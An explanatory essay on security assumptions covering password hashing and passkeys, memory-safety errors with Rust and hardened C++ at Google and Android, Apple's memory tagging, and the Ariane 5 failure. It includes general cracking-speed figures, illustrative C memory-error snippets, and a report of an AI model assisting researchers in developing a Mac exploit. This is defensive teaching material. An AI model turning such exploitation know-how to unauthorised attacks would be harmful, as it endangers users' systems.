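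Coral's own solution is a *one-way hash*, a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Educated Guesswork's *A look at password security, Part I*, a blog post on the history of passwords, explains how it works. When Alice chooses a password, the server stores only its hash. When she logs in, the server hashes what she types and compares the results:

```
login(user, typed):
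    return hash(typed) == stored[user]
```

An attacker who copies the file can't log in with Alice's hash, because the server would hash it again and get a different value. If Alice's browser did the hashing instead of the server, the attacker could log in by sending the copied hash.

With hashing, the system is still safe if somebody reads the file, as long as the password is hard to guess. Hashing has therefore removed the assumption that nobody reads the file. Other assumptions remain. An attacker who can also *change* the file can replace Alice's hash with the hash of a password they know. The server also holds her password in memory for a moment at each login, and Coral mentions that somebody might read it there.

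### Seven hidden keys

Amber doesn't see why hashing is fundamentally different from her own idea. She argues that an attacker would have to steal two things instead of one, which is surely more secure. Coral asks whether seven keys in seven hiding places would then be practically unbreakable. Amber finds this silly but can't say why.

Coral explains that the thefts are not independent. An attacker who has read both the encrypted file and one hidden key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can then read the other keys too. This is the correlated failure described earlier. The extra keys can also do harm, because the code that hides the fourth key may contain the bug that exposes the disk.

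This argument is strong when all the keys are on one machine, but weaker when one is in separate hardware that the attacker has to break into by other means. Coral's second argument also covers this case. A server that can recover Alice's password will do so under some circumstances, and an attacker may be able to create them without reading any keys.

Coral still accepts extra layers of defence, provided that the main one can hold on its own and the others don't make the system harder to understand. She would still protect the file, in case the hash function turns out to be broken and because nobody needs to read the file. She would also add *salts* (explained below), in case some users have weak passwords.

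The history of Unix, an operating system from the 1970s, supports her point about the protected file. According to Educated Guesswork, the designers of Unix hashed the passwords and let every user read the file. People soon wrote programs that used the file to guess passwords, and Unix systems eventually moved the hashes to a file that ordinary users couldn't read.

### Guessing from a stolen file

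Those programs exploited the remaining assumption, that passwords are hard to guess. An attacker who has the file can hash guesses on their own computer and look for a match, so the server can't slow them down or lock the account.

Educated Guesswork puts the fastest cracking systems at about 2³⁶ (69 billion) guesses a second. There are 26⁸ (about 209 billion) passwords of eight lower-case letters, so such a system can try them all in about three seconds.

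Without salts, those three seconds are enough to test the guesses against every account in the file, because the attacker can compare each hashed guess with all the stored hashes. A salt is a random value that the server stores next to each hash and mixes into the password before hashing it. Two users with the same password then have different hashes, and the attacker has to hash every guess again for each account.

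The other defence is a deliberately slow hash function. If each guess takes 100,000 times as long, so does the whole search. Users don't notice the delay if a login takes less than about a second. The table shows how long an attacker needs to try all passwords of eight lower-case letters, assuming that the slow function slows the attacker's hardware by the same factor.

| Storage | One account | A million accounts |
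|---|---|---|
| Fast hash, no salt | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Fast hash, salt | 3 seconds | 35 days |
| Slow hash, no salt | 3.5 days | 3.5 days |
| Slow hash, salt | 3.5 days | 9,600 years |

Salts don't help protect an account that an attacker singles out, so they only partly address Coral's worry about weak passwords. Slow hashing helps there, but not if the password is a common one such as "password". Even with the slow function, an attacker can try the million most common passwords on one account in about 1.5 seconds.

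Coral recommends writing such assumptions down as plain facts. Coral's two examples are that every password has at least 50 *bits of entropy*, meaning it is at least as hard to guess as a random choice among 2⁵⁰ possibilities, and that no attacker can make more than a trillion tries. If both are true, an attacker has less than one chance in a thousand of guessing a given password.

To justify the second statement, Coral assumes that the system rejects attempts less than a second apart and that the attacker uses fewer than 300,000 connections for less than a month, which allows about 800 billion tries. But this calculation assumes that the attacker guesses through the login page. With the stolen file and a fast hash, a trillion tries take 15 seconds, and all 2⁵⁰ possibilities take four and a half hours. Coral's limit on the number of tries therefore relies on the file staying secret, which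 is the assumption that hashing was supposed to remove. With the slow hash, trying all the possibilities takes 52 years.

In a LessWrong comment on Yudkowsky's (2017) dialogue, a former security consultant called daozaich estimated that 30 bits of entropy are often enough while attackers have to use a login page that limits attempts. By the same estimate, once somebody has stolen the database, passwords below 45 bits are lost, even if the site used salts and a good slow hash function.

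### LinkedIn, Adobe and current guidance

Two large breaches show how much each half of this advice helps. In 2012, attackers published millions of password hashes from LinkedIn, which had used a fast hash function without salts, as in the first row of the table. People who downloaded the list soon recovered many of the passwords.

In 2013, attackers stole a file of many millions of passwords from Adobe, which had encrypted them instead of hashing them. Adobe used one key for all of them and a method that gave identical passwords identical encrypted forms. It also stored users' password hints unencrypted. Anyone with the file could pick a common encrypted value, read the hints from all the users who shared it, and work out the password without the key.

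Neither design was better for everyone. A long random password was unlikely to be cracked at LinkedIn, but at Adobe its safety depended on the key staying secret. A weak but unusual password with no hint was safer at Adobe as long as the attackers lacked the key, because without it they couldn't test their guesses.

Current guidance combines the two. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, require salts and a hash function with an adjustable amount of computation, which sites should increase as computers get faster. As a second line of defence, they also recommend a step that uses a secret key like one of Amber's, stored separately and preferably in protected hardware. While that key stays secret, a thief can't practically guess passwords from the file. If the key leaks, the salted hash still slows guessing.

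NIST also tries to make the remaining assumption true more often. A password that is the only safeguard must have at least 15 characters. At 2³⁶ guesses a second, searching every combination of 15 lower-case letters would take over 770 years, even with a fast hash. But few people choose random letters, so sites must also reject passwords on a blocklist of common or stolen ones. They must not require a mixture of capitals, digits and symbols. Coral also criticises that rule, because it leads people to turn "rainbow" into "rA1nbow!", and prefers to measure entropy. NIST's blocklist is a cruder check, meant mainly to stop guessing through the login page.

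### Passkeys

In the same comment, daozaich also proposed that the server store only a public key, which can verify digital signatures but not produce them. The user's browser would compute the matching private key from the password, so someone with the server's file could still guess a weak password.

*Passkeys* avoid this by using a random private key. When Alice registers with a website, her phone creates a pair of keys for that site and sends it the public key. To log her in, the site sends a random number. Alice unlocks her phone with a fingerprint or a PIN, the phone signs the number with the private key, and the site verifies the signature.

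A thief who copies the public keys can't use them to log in, and can't guess the private keys because there are far too many possibilities. The site no longer relies on users to choose strong passwords. Unlike hashing, passkeys also protect against *phishing*, in which a fake website asks for a password and passes it on to the attacker. Alice's phone uses a passkey only for the website it belongs to, so a fake site gets nothing it can use.

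NIST sets three levels of assurance for logins. At the middle level, sites must offer at least one method that resists phishing, and at the highest level they must require one. US federal agencies must require their own staff to use such a method.

The figures on passkey adoption come largely from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes passkeys. Its report *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) estimates that 5 billion passkeys are in use. In its survey of 11,000 adults in ten countries, 75% had enabled a passkey on at least one account. But 57% of the 1,400 organisations it surveyed said their employees mostly sign in with a method open to phishing, usually a password with or without a code.

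Figures on actual logins are lower than those on enabled accounts. Biometric Update's *Passkeys move from availability to everyday use, FIDO Index finds* covers 15 consumer services. Among those that measured passkey sign-ins, passkeys averaged 36% of successful sign-ins, up from 26% a year earlier. All eight services that tracked phishing had fewer successful attacks after they introduced passkeys. However, the services chose to take part, and they may have improved other defences at the same time. Muncaster (2026), in *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*, reports slow growth in data from the password manager Dashlane too.

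If a site still accepts a password in place of a passkey, an attacker can ignore the passkey and attack the password. Alice's passkey makes her own logins safer, but the site still relies on the assumption that passwords are hard to guess until it stops accepting them.

With passkeys, security also depends more on Alice's devices. Her phone must keep the private key secret and not sign for anyone else. Many passkeys are *synced*, meaning a company such as Apple or Google copies them to her other devices. She can then lose her phone without losing access to her accounts, but the syncing service becomes a trusted component. NIST doesn't allow synced passkeys at its highest assurance level, because their private keys can leave the device.

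Someone who loses every device needs another way to sign in, which can be less secure than the passkey. In the FIDO Alliance survey, 89% of organisations were confident that they could restore an employee's access. Of those, 51% attributed their confidence to a recovery process run by administrators, and 40% to a manager or colleague who vouches for the person. An attacker who can fool the administrator or the colleague doesn't need the private key. The survey didn't measure how often organisations had been deceived this way.

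### A difference in degree or in kind

The dialogue presents ordinary paranoia and the deeper skill behind hashing as distinct ways of thinking, and suggests that many people will never acquire the second. John Maxwell, who had recently taken a computer security course, objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. He guessed that the two lie on a continuum, and argued that most software is insecure because organisations lack even ordinary paranoia. One company he worked for had suffered a major breach and hired expensive consultants, but never took a basic step that would have prevented the same fault from recurring.

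Maxwell also mentions that the exam scores in his course had a single peak, whereas they should have had two if people either had the talent or lacked it. This is weak evidence, since an exam may mostly test what students have memorised. abramdemski sides with Yudkowsky, arguing that building a tight security argument takes a different mindset from finding holes, because someone can keep finding and patching holes forever.

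The password case shows how far the two designs differ, though it can't settle a question about talent. For a long random password, the difference is one of kind, because reading the file reveals the password only if it was stored unhashed. For the passwords many people choose, hashing only delays an attacker by seconds or days, depending on the hash function, so Maxwell's continuum describes that case better. Passkeys restore the difference in kind because every private key is random.

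Inventing the one-way hash may well have taken unusual insight, but any programmer can use it by following NIST's instructions. Coral accepts something similar when she asks ordinary programmers to learn the standard deep ideas and consult a professional. LinkedIn's programmers had already adopted the deep idea by hashing the passwords, but they left out the salts and the slow function. A routine review against the standard advice of the time would have caught both omissions.

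## Memory errors: safer languages against static analysis and hardening

Hashing protects stored passwords, but a server still holds Alice's password in memory for a moment each time she logs in. In 2014, researchers disclosed a fault called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, an encryption library that many web servers used. A visitor could send a short message, claim that it was much longer, and ask for it back. The server would return the message along with whatever was next to it in memory, which could include other people's passwords.

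Heartbleed was a *memory error*, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch at that moment. Such errors are common in C and C++, the languages used to write most operating systems and browsers. Engineers can add checks to this code and run testing tools on it, or write in a language that rules out most of these errors.

### Two errors in a few lines of C

The simplest memory error is an *out-of-bounds access*:

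```
int ratings[10];
ratings[i] = 5;
```

The array `ratings` has room for ten numbers, at positions 0 to 9. Writing to `ratings[i]` is safe only on the assumption that `i` is in that range. If `i` is 10, the program usually keeps running and writes the 5 into whatever comes after the array in memory, which may be another variable.

A *use after free* takes four lines:

```
struct user *alice = malloc(sizeof *alice);
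free(alice);
struct user *bob = malloc(sizeof *bob);
alice->is_admin = 1;
```

Here `malloc` requests a piece of memory for a user's record, and `free` gives it back. The variable `alice` is a *pointer*, which holds the address of that memory even after it is freed. Bob's record may receive the same piece of memory, in which case the last line makes Bob an administrator. The assumption is that nobody uses a pointer after the program has freed its memory. This is easy to check in four lines, but in a large program the line that frees the memory and the line that uses it may be in different files written by different people.

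Checks in C can also disappear. The C standard lists more than 200 kinds of *undefined behaviour*, which are operations after which a program may do anything at all. Both errors above are on the list, and so is adding two whole numbers whose sum is too large for the number format. The compiler may assume that none of these ever happens. Kern (2025), in *Safe Coding*, a technical report from Google, shows the effect on code that reads an array of 42 numbers:

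```
if (base < 0 || off < 0) return -1;
int idx = base + off;
if (idx < 0) return -2;
if (idx >= 42) return -3;
return a[idx];
```

If `base` is the largest possible number and `off` is 2, the sum normally wraps round to a negative number, which the test `idx < 0` should catch. But if overflow never happens, two non-negative numbers can't have a negative sum, so the test is unnecessary. GCC 14.2, a widely used C compiler, deletes it when optimisation is on. The program then reads memory far outside the array, despite the check in its source code.

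### What Rust removes and what it checks

Rust is a newer language for the same kind of low-level work. Each piece of memory has one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner goes away. Other variables can hold references to it, but only if the compiler can establish that none of them outlives the memory. A use after free in Rust would look like this:

```
let alice = Box::new(100);
let note = &alice;
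drop(alice);
println!("{}", note);
```

The variable `alice` owns memory containing the number 100, and `note` refers to it. `drop` would free that memory before the last line uses it, so the compiler rejects the program. This check happens during compilation and adds no computing time when the program runs. Java, Go and Python solve the same problem with a *garbage collector*, which runs alongside the program and frees memory only when the program can no longer reach it. This is easier for the programmer but takes some computing time.

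Array accesses are harder, because the compiler often can't know what `i` will be. Rust therefore adds a runtime check to `ratings[i]`. In Kern's simplified version of Rust's standard list type, the access works roughly like this:

```
if i >= self.len { panic!("no such element") }
unsafe { &*self.buf.add(i) }
```

The expression after `unsafe` is the same unchecked access as in C. With the checked access, the program *panics* if the index is too large, which normally means it stops. Other memory stays intact, but stopping can also do damage, as it did at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025. Kern therefore writes that a runtime check downgrades a condition rather than removing it. An index that is too large becomes an ordinary fault with a predictable result instead of a security problem.

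Rust does remove the assumption that every programmer remembers to write the check. The online shop's ranking code needed a separate check before every division, but in Rust the check is part of the access, so new code gets it automatically. The programmer can also write `ratings.get(i)`, which may return nothing, as in the simplest repair of King's `head`.

### Google's argument for safe abstractions

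Kern generalises from this example. A *risky operation* is one that is safe only if the programmer has first made some condition true. A function that contains a risky operation and relies on its callers to meet the condition is also risky, and so are the functions that call it without meeting the condition. Soon nobody can tell whether one line is safe without understanding the whole program.

His remedy is the *safe abstraction*, a module that ensures the condition itself, so its callers don't have to. Rust's list type is an example. The compiler, or an automated check on all new code, forbids the risky operation everywhere else. A developer who needs the operation must get the module added to an allowlist, which gives experts a chance to review it first.

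Most of this moves assumptions rather than removing them. Thousands of application developers no longer have to get the condition right, but the people who wrote the module and the compiler do. Kern considers this a good exchange because, in Google's experience, most faults came from application developers who made mistakes when using a risky operation directly, not from subtle errors in well-reviewed libraries. He also notes that reviewers usually rely on careful informal reasoning, not formal proof, and that some languages, such as Java, have features that let a program change a module's private data. He adds that the method protects well-meaning developers from their own mistakes but doesn't protect a company from a malicious developer.

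### Array accesses that need no check

A type can sometimes make even the bounds check unnecessary. Ada, an older language designed for safety, allows these declarations:

```
type Small is range 0 .. 9;
type SmallArray is array(Small) of Integer;
```

A value of type `Small` can't be 10, so the compiler can leave out the bounds check when the program uses that value to index a `SmallArray`. The program has to check an ordinary number only once, when converting it to `Small`. This follows King's "parse, don't validate" and also makes the program faster.

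In *Safe Low-Level Code Without Overhead is Practical*, Pirelli and Candea wrote drivers for a network card, first in C without safety checks and then in Ada, Rust and C#. These drivers pass data packets to and from the card. At 10 gigabits per second, a driver has 67 nanoseconds for each of the smallest packets, so even small delays matter. Pirelli and Candea had to add some types to Rust and C#. They also used 8-bit numbers to access arrays of 256 items. Such a number never exceeds 255, so the access needs no check, and both compilers already supported leaving it out.

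The researchers found no compiler-inserted checks in the compiled Ada, Rust and C# drivers. These drivers were about as fast as the C version, and the Rust driver handled somewhat more traffic.

The safety of these drivers still depends on about 200 lines of extension code in each of Rust and C#, which the researchers believe is correct but did not prove so. The drivers also need unsafe operations at start-up to find the card. A bug similar to use after free is still possible too. The drivers reuse a fixed pool of memory buffers instead of freeing them, so a faulty driver could let the card fill a buffer while the program is still reading the previous packet from it. This can mix up two packets but can't harm other programs.

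The drivers were easy to read but hard to write, because a small change in the source could greatly change the compiled result. Few programs need this much effort. Pirelli and Candea also tested a C# driver with the usual runtime checks, and the checks affected its speed less than the choice of compiler affected the C driver's.

### The figures from Android

Google began to favour memory-safe languages for new Android code around 2019. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, according to Kern, and 24% by 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not shrink just because other vulnerabilities became more common. Most of Android's existing code remained in C and C++, so changing how developers wrote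 new code was apparently enough to make a large difference.

Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, also compares the languages directly:

| Measure | Rust | C and C++ |
|---|---|---|
| Memory vulnerabilities per million lines | 0.2 | about 1,000 |
| Rollbacks of medium and large changes | about a quarter of the C++ rate | |
| Time in code review | about 25% less than C++ | |
| Revisions needed for a change of similar size | about 20% fewer than C++ | |

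To roll back a change is to withdraw it after adding it, usually because it caused a problem. The rollback and review figures are ratios, and the charts they come from don't show absolute rates.

The figure of 0.2 per million lines comes from a single vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust. Even with a count this small, luck alone can't explain the gap between Rust and C and C++. Five vulnerabilities would have given a density of one per million lines, still a thousandth of the figure for C and C++.

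Differences between the two bodies of code are a more serious problem. Researchers and attackers have had many years to find the faults counted in the historical C and C++ figure, while much of the Rust code is only a few years old. Developers also chose which parts of Android to write in Rust, and older C++ code was written when testing tools were worse. But new code usually contains more faults than code that people have used and repaired for a decade, which makes the low figure for Rust more impressive. These differences are unlikely to account for a factor of a thousand. However, Rust's advantage over C++ code of the same age and purpose could be much smaller than a thousandfold, and Google has not published that comparison.

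The figures on rollbacks and reviews come from a better comparison. Vander Stoep counts only changes by Android's own developers, matches them by size, and notes that many of the developers write both languages. But nobody assigned work to a language at random. Rust changes probably extend recent components more often, while C++ changes more often modify old ones that nobody fully understands. So the figures make it hard to argue that Rust slows experienced teams down, but they don't show that a team would have a quarter as many rollbacks if it switched.

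### Unsafe blocks and the bug that didn't ship

An operating system has to communicate with hardware and with older C code, and the Rust compiler can't verify what happens there. Programmers put such operations in blocks marked `unsafe`, which contain about 4% of Android's Rust code, or around 200,000 lines. If these blocks had memory vulnerabilities at the same rate as Android's C and C++ code, they would contain about 200, but Google has found one. Vander Stoep suggests this is likely because an `unsafe` block leaves most of Rust's checks switched on, programmers enclose these blocks in modules with a safe interface, and reviewers read them with extra care.

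More than 4% of the code needs this care, however. Kern points out that reviewers have to examine the whole module around an `unsafe` block. In the list type above, an ordinary line elsewhere in the module that sets `len` too high would make the bounds check useless.

The one vulnerability was in CrabbyAVIF, a program that reads images in the AVIF format. Code in an `unsafe` block could write past the end of a buffer. The Hacker News reports a severity score of 8.1 out of 10, but Google found the fault before it reached a public release.

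Attackers could not have exploited the overflow on most phones anyway, because of a safeguard unrelated to Rust. Android's default *allocator*, the code that hands out and reclaims memory, is Scudo. It puts *guard pages* around large pieces of memory, and any access to a guard page crashes the program. The overflow ran into one of these pages, so it caused a crash instead of silently damaging other data. The crash also helped engineers find the fault, although this took longer than necessary because the crash report didn't clearly show an overflow.

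Scudo still worked when the main defence turned out to have a flaw, which is what Coral wanted from a protected password file. Google does not yet require every phone manufacturer to use Scudo, so some phones may lack it.

### The cost of rewriting

Google has roughly a billion lines of C++ code, according to its slides on C++ safety (Google, 2025). Rewriting all of it is not feasible for now, so engineers have to choose which parts to replace.

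Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband* describes one such choice. The modem in a Pixel phone processes data from the mobile network, and researchers have taken control of Pixel modems over the internet. For the Pixel 10, engineers used an existing Rust library to replace the modem code that reads DNS replies, which give the network addresses for domain names. The library brought in more than 30 other packages. The new code takes up 371 kilobytes, which was acceptable in a modem but would be too much for some smaller devices.

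Combining Rust with the old code also worsened the modem's performance and power use, until engineers found that the Rust build had accidentally replaced the modem's own fast routines for copying and filling memory. Most of the modem's tens of megabytes of code is still memory-unsafe, and the new Rust parser passes its results to C functions.

Code that nobody replaces can stay dangerous for years. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) reports a critical out-of-bounds write in C++ code that creates preview images on Android. The flaw might let an attacker take over a phone without its owner tapping anything. The file's copyright notice is from 2017, but it is unclear when the flaw first appeared.

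### Bounds checks for existing C++

The best results for this old code come from a change that left nearly all of it unchanged. Most C++ programs store lists in `std::vector`, a standard library type that, like C arrays, traditionally let a program read past the end of the list. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes the company's switch to a hardened version of the library that checks the index on every access to a vector's elements.

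The checks slowed Google's services by an average of 0.30%. They uncovered more than 1,000 bugs, some over ten years old, and Google expects them to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 a year. After engineers fixed the bugs, the rate of *segmentation faults* (crashes caused by forbidden memory accesses) fell by 30%. The checks also disrupted an attack by Google's own security testers and would have stopped an earlier one.

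Google had to introduce the checks slowly. A program that reads one number past the end of a list may have worked for years without visible harm, and a check that stops it can cause an outage. Failures added by a check are the risk *a* in the first section's formula. Google's engineers first ran the checks in tests, where they found and fixed hundreds of bugs. After another trial period outside live use, they extended the checks to live services over several months.

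Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov (2025), in *Practical Security in Production*, discuss the benefits of keeping such checks enabled in the finished product. Khlebnikov and Lakos allowed programmers to switch off defensive checks there to gain speed. If the checks slow a program by 0.30%, few programmers have a good reason to do so.

C++26, the newest version of the C++ standard, adopts library hardening, which compilers previously offered in incompatible forms (Dargo, 2026, *C++26*). Sutter, a long-standing member of the C++ standards committee, adds that reading a local variable before giving it a value is no longer undefined behaviour in the new version. Programmers only have to recompile their code to benefit.

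The hardened `std::vector` and Rust's list type perform the same bounds check, but a C++ programmer can bypass it by taking a raw pointer into the list, without having to write `unsafe`. Google is therefore moving its C++ code to stricter rules that require a check on every buffer access. Bounds checks also don't prevent use after free. In Google's analysis of memory errors that attackers exploited between 2014 and 2023, out-of-bounds accesses made up 40%.

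### Memory tags in Apple's chips

Hardware can catch both errors. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, announced in September 2025 with the iPhone 17, builds on a chip feature that attaches a secret tag to each small piece of memory. A pointer carries the tag of the memory it was created for, and the chip blocks any access where the tags differ. Neighbouring pieces have different tags, so the chip blocks an overflow from one into the next. When the allocator reuses freed memory, it changes the tag. In the C example, the old pointer `alice` would no longer match the memory that now holds Bob's record, and the system could stop the program before Bob became an administrator.

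The design relies on attackers not learning the tags. Researchers had shown how to get around tagging on Google's Pixel phones by exploiting the way processors guess which instructions come next. Apple designed its chips so that the tags don't affect these guesses. It also rejected a faster mode that reports a bad access only after it has happened, because an attacker could exploit the delay.

Some overflows remain possible. If Alice's name and her `is_admin` setting are in the same record, they share a tag, so a name that is too long can still overwrite the setting. Apple says that the protection does not stop overflows within one piece of memory, but that these are extremely rare.

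Apple's attack specialists spent five years testing the design. They tried to rebuild real past attacks on the protected system, swapping in new bugs where the old ones no longer worked, and could not get any of them to run. This is good evidence that the protection makes attacks harder, which is all that Apple claims, although Apple was testing its own product.

In May 2026, the security company Calif successfully attacked a Mac with Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement switched on. The attack gave an ordinary user full control of the computer, according to the announcement Tsai quotes in *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit*. Calif still credits Apple with making such attacks significantly harder. The attack required a user account on the machine, so it doesn't show that attackers can break into a protected iPhone remotely.

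### Fuzzing and static analysis

Engineers can also look for memory errors before they release a program. *Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. Testers often combine it with *sanitizers*, extra checks that report a memory error as soon as it occurs but are usually too slow for everyday use. Fuzzing requires no rewriting and doesn't slow the finished product. It also produces an input that triggers the fault, so developers waste little time on false alarms. But it can only find faults that its inputs trigger. Google credits fuzzing and sanitizers with revealing the size of the problem but considers them "not enough to move the needle" for a billion lines of C++.

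Static analysis can examine code that no test input reaches, but it misses many vulnerabilities. Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers for Vulnerability Detection*, ran six tools on 27 real C programs with 192 known vulnerabilities. The tools missed between 47% and 80% of them. Combining several tools reduced the misses to between 30% and 69%, but gave developers more warnings to read.

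Rust's compiler also uses static analysis when it rejects a use after free. It is much more reliable than a bug-finding tool because it works like an allowlist, accepting only code that it can show follows the ownership rules. A bug-finding tool works like a blocklist, reporting the mistakes it recognises and letting everything else through. Because Rust's compiler is stricter, it also rejects some safe programs. For example, a list in which every item points to both of its neighbours doesn't fit Rust's rules, and programmers usually need `unsafe` code to build one.

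Tools for C++ can work in a similar way. Google's 2025 conference talk *Safer C at Scale with Static Analysis* recommends using static analysis to rule out whole classes of bugs instead of looking for individual ones. Kern adds that large existing programs are difficult to analyse, and that it is easier to write code that a simple tool can verify.

### AI systems that find vulnerabilities

The team that attacked the Mac used Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic. According to the announcement that Tsai quotes, the model helped find the bugs and assisted throughout the development of the attack. The researchers are experts, and we can't tell from one success how much of the work the model could have done alone or how often it fails.

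It does weaken an assumption that has protected a lot of old code, which is that few people have the skill and patience to find its remaining faults. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix faults in their own programs, including ones that static analysis has missed. That would favour keeping and repairing the old code. But attackers can also learn from each fix where the fault was, and Cybernews warns that AI can help them work backwards from a published fix fairly quickly.

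Android's source code for a fix becomes public 48 hours after the security bulletin, but phone manufacturers may take much longer to deliver the fix. About 43.6% of active Android devices run versions that no longer receive fixes. If one of those versions contains the same fault, its users stay exposed while attackers can study the fix.

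## The loss of Ariane 5: exception handling and an assumption about the flight

The bounds checks in Rust and hardened C++ stop a program when they find an error, which is usually better than letting it damage other data. But on 4 June 1996, a program that stopped on an error caused the loss of Ariane 5, the European Space Agency's new launcher. The rocket flew normally for the first 36 seconds after its main engine ignited, then swerved, broke up and exploded about four kilometres above the ground.

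The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a single number that was too large for its format. Searchers recovered both of the navigation units involved from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad, and the units' memories still held details of the failure. When engineers ran the same software on the ground with the recorded flight path, it failed in the same way.

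### Why the alignment function ran in flight

A navigation unit on Ariane 5 measures the rocket's turns and accelerations to calculate which way it is pointing and how fast it is moving. The unit sends the results to the main computer, which steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. Before launch, an *alignment function* works out the unit's starting orientation from the direction of gravity and the Earth's rotation. This only works while the rocket stands still on the pad, so the function's results are meaningless after lift-off.

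The function nevertheless kept running for about 40 seconds of the flight, because of a requirement from earlier Ariane rockets. On Ariane 4, the navigation units switched to flight mode nine seconds before ignition. Four seconds later, the rocket began other steps that took hours to reset. Controllers who halted the countdown between those two moments could resume quickly only if the alignment was still valid, because a new one took at least 45 minutes. Engineers therefore let the function run for 50 seconds after flight mode began, which gave the ground equipment time to take back control. Controllers used this feature once, in 1989.

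Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature. Its engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software, presumably because they didn't want to change a program that worked well, which is often a good reason.

### Seven conversions, four of them protected

The alignment function produces a value called the *horizontal bias*, which indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the horizontal speed that the unit measures. The program calculated it as a 64-bit floating-point number and converted it to a 16-bit whole number, which can only range from −32,768 to 32,767.

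The engineers knew that such conversions could fail. They examined every operation that could signal an error and found seven variables that might be too large to convert. They protected four and left three unprotected, because protection takes computing time and they wanted to use at most 80% of the computer's capacity. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or far below the limit for conversion.

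This assumption held for the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast. In terms of the four-step method, the engineers had found the assumption but validated it only for Ariane 4.

Several companies and agencies made this decision together. They also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the navigation unit's requirements. The board found no evidence that anyone had used flight-path data to check the three unprotected variables. The source code didn't explain why they were unprotected, and the project had so much other documentation that outside reviewers were unlikely to notice the assumption.

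### From the exception to the explosion

Ariane 5 carried two navigation units with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other was a backup that ran alongside it. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the horizontal bias in the backup unit became too large for the conversion, which signalled an error.

The specification required the unit to respond to every such error by reporting the failure, storing the details in permanent memory and shutting down its processor. The unit could not restart in flight, because its orientation would be too difficult to recalculate. Shutting down makes sense if a component has broken, since the other unit is probably still working. But the other unit was running the same program on the same flight, and it shut down about 0.05 seconds later.

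The main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit was now sending diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the air tore off its boosters, and the rocket destroyed itself automatically, as designed.

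The hardware in both navigation units was working. If the conversion had produced a meaningless number without signalling an error, Ariane 5 would probably have kept flying, because the alignment function no longer had a purpose. In the first section's formula, this loss counts toward *a*, the failures that a safeguard adds.

### Four repairs

Engineers could have protected the conversion by limiting the number first:

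`result = to_int16(min(max(bias, -32768), 32767))`

A bias of 50,000 would then become 32,767, which is wrong but harmless after lift-off. The other two unprotected variables would have needed the same runtime check.

A different reaction to the exception would have covered all three variables, as well as errors that nobody had foreseen. The program could have stopped only the alignment function, or the unit could have continued to send its best estimate of the rocket's orientation. But a unit with broken hardware would then also keep sending data, and the main computer might not switch to the backup.

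Testing with Ariane 5's real flight path would have exposed the fault on the ground. The unit's manufacturer could have put it on a turntable and fed it simulated accelerations. The main contractor also ran many simulations of complete flights, but used software models in place of the real navigation units. It had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because the simulation could not supply precise enough signals and partly because the contractor considered the units already qualified. The board accepted the technical arguments but thought a less precise test of the whole system would have been better.

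The fourth repair is to switch off the alignment function at lift-off. Trevor Kletz's motto that what you don't have can't leak applies here. The program no longer calculates the horizontal bias during the flight, so the size of the bias doesn't matter.

| Repair | Effect on the assumption that the horizontal bias fits into 16 bits | What the design still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the conversion | Keeps it and checks it during the flight | Engineers find every conversion that needs protection, and the substitute value is harmless |
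| Keep sending data after an exception | Keeps it but limits the damage if it is false | The data are still good enough to steer by |
| Test with the real flight path | Keeps it and checks it before the flight | Real flights resemble the tested ones |
| Switch off alignment at lift-off | Removes it for the flight | The unit detects lift-off correctly, and no other function causes an exception |

Only the last repair removes the assumption, and it would have used no computing time in flight. But if a function that the rocket does need had signalled an error, both units would still have shut down.

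The board therefore recommended several repairs, the first of which was to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off and, more generally, to run no software in flight that the flight doesn't need. It also recommended complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible, and said that no sensor should stop sending its best data. It told the project to list all the flight software's implicit assumptions about the values it receives and compare them with the limits of the equipment. According to ESA's July 1996 statement, *Ariane 501*, the programme would switch off the alignment function, stop shutting down the processor after a fault, and simulate real flight paths on the navigation unit's electronics.

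### Would a written contract have prevented the loss?

Bertrand Meyer, who had argued against redundant checks, saw the accident as a case for his contracts. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, cite media reports of a half-billion-dollar loss. They blame the reuse of the code without a precise statement of what it required. The limit on the horizontal bias appeared in an obscure part of a document, but not in the code. They accept the engineers' decision to leave out the check, because anyone who has proved that something can't happen is entitled not to test for it.

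They propose writing it as a precondition in Eiffel, Meyer's programming language:

`require horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`

They think this would probably have saved the rocket. The precondition might have failed visibly during testing. It could also have stayed on in flight, though they doubt that the computer had time to spare. Most importantly, they think any competent review team would have compared every precondition with the code that had to satisfy it, and noticed that Ariane 5 didn't stay within Ariane 4's limit.

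In *Critique of "The lessons of Ariane"* (1997), Ken Garlington, who had worked on flight control software for military aircraft since 1984, disagrees on almost every point. He argues that a contract would have helped only if someone had written the right precondition. Reviewers with the right knowledge would then have had to pick out this line among very many and have Ariane 5's flight path available. The engineers considered an overflow practically impossible, so they might not have written the precondition. The project had also deliberately kept the flight path out of the unit's requirements.

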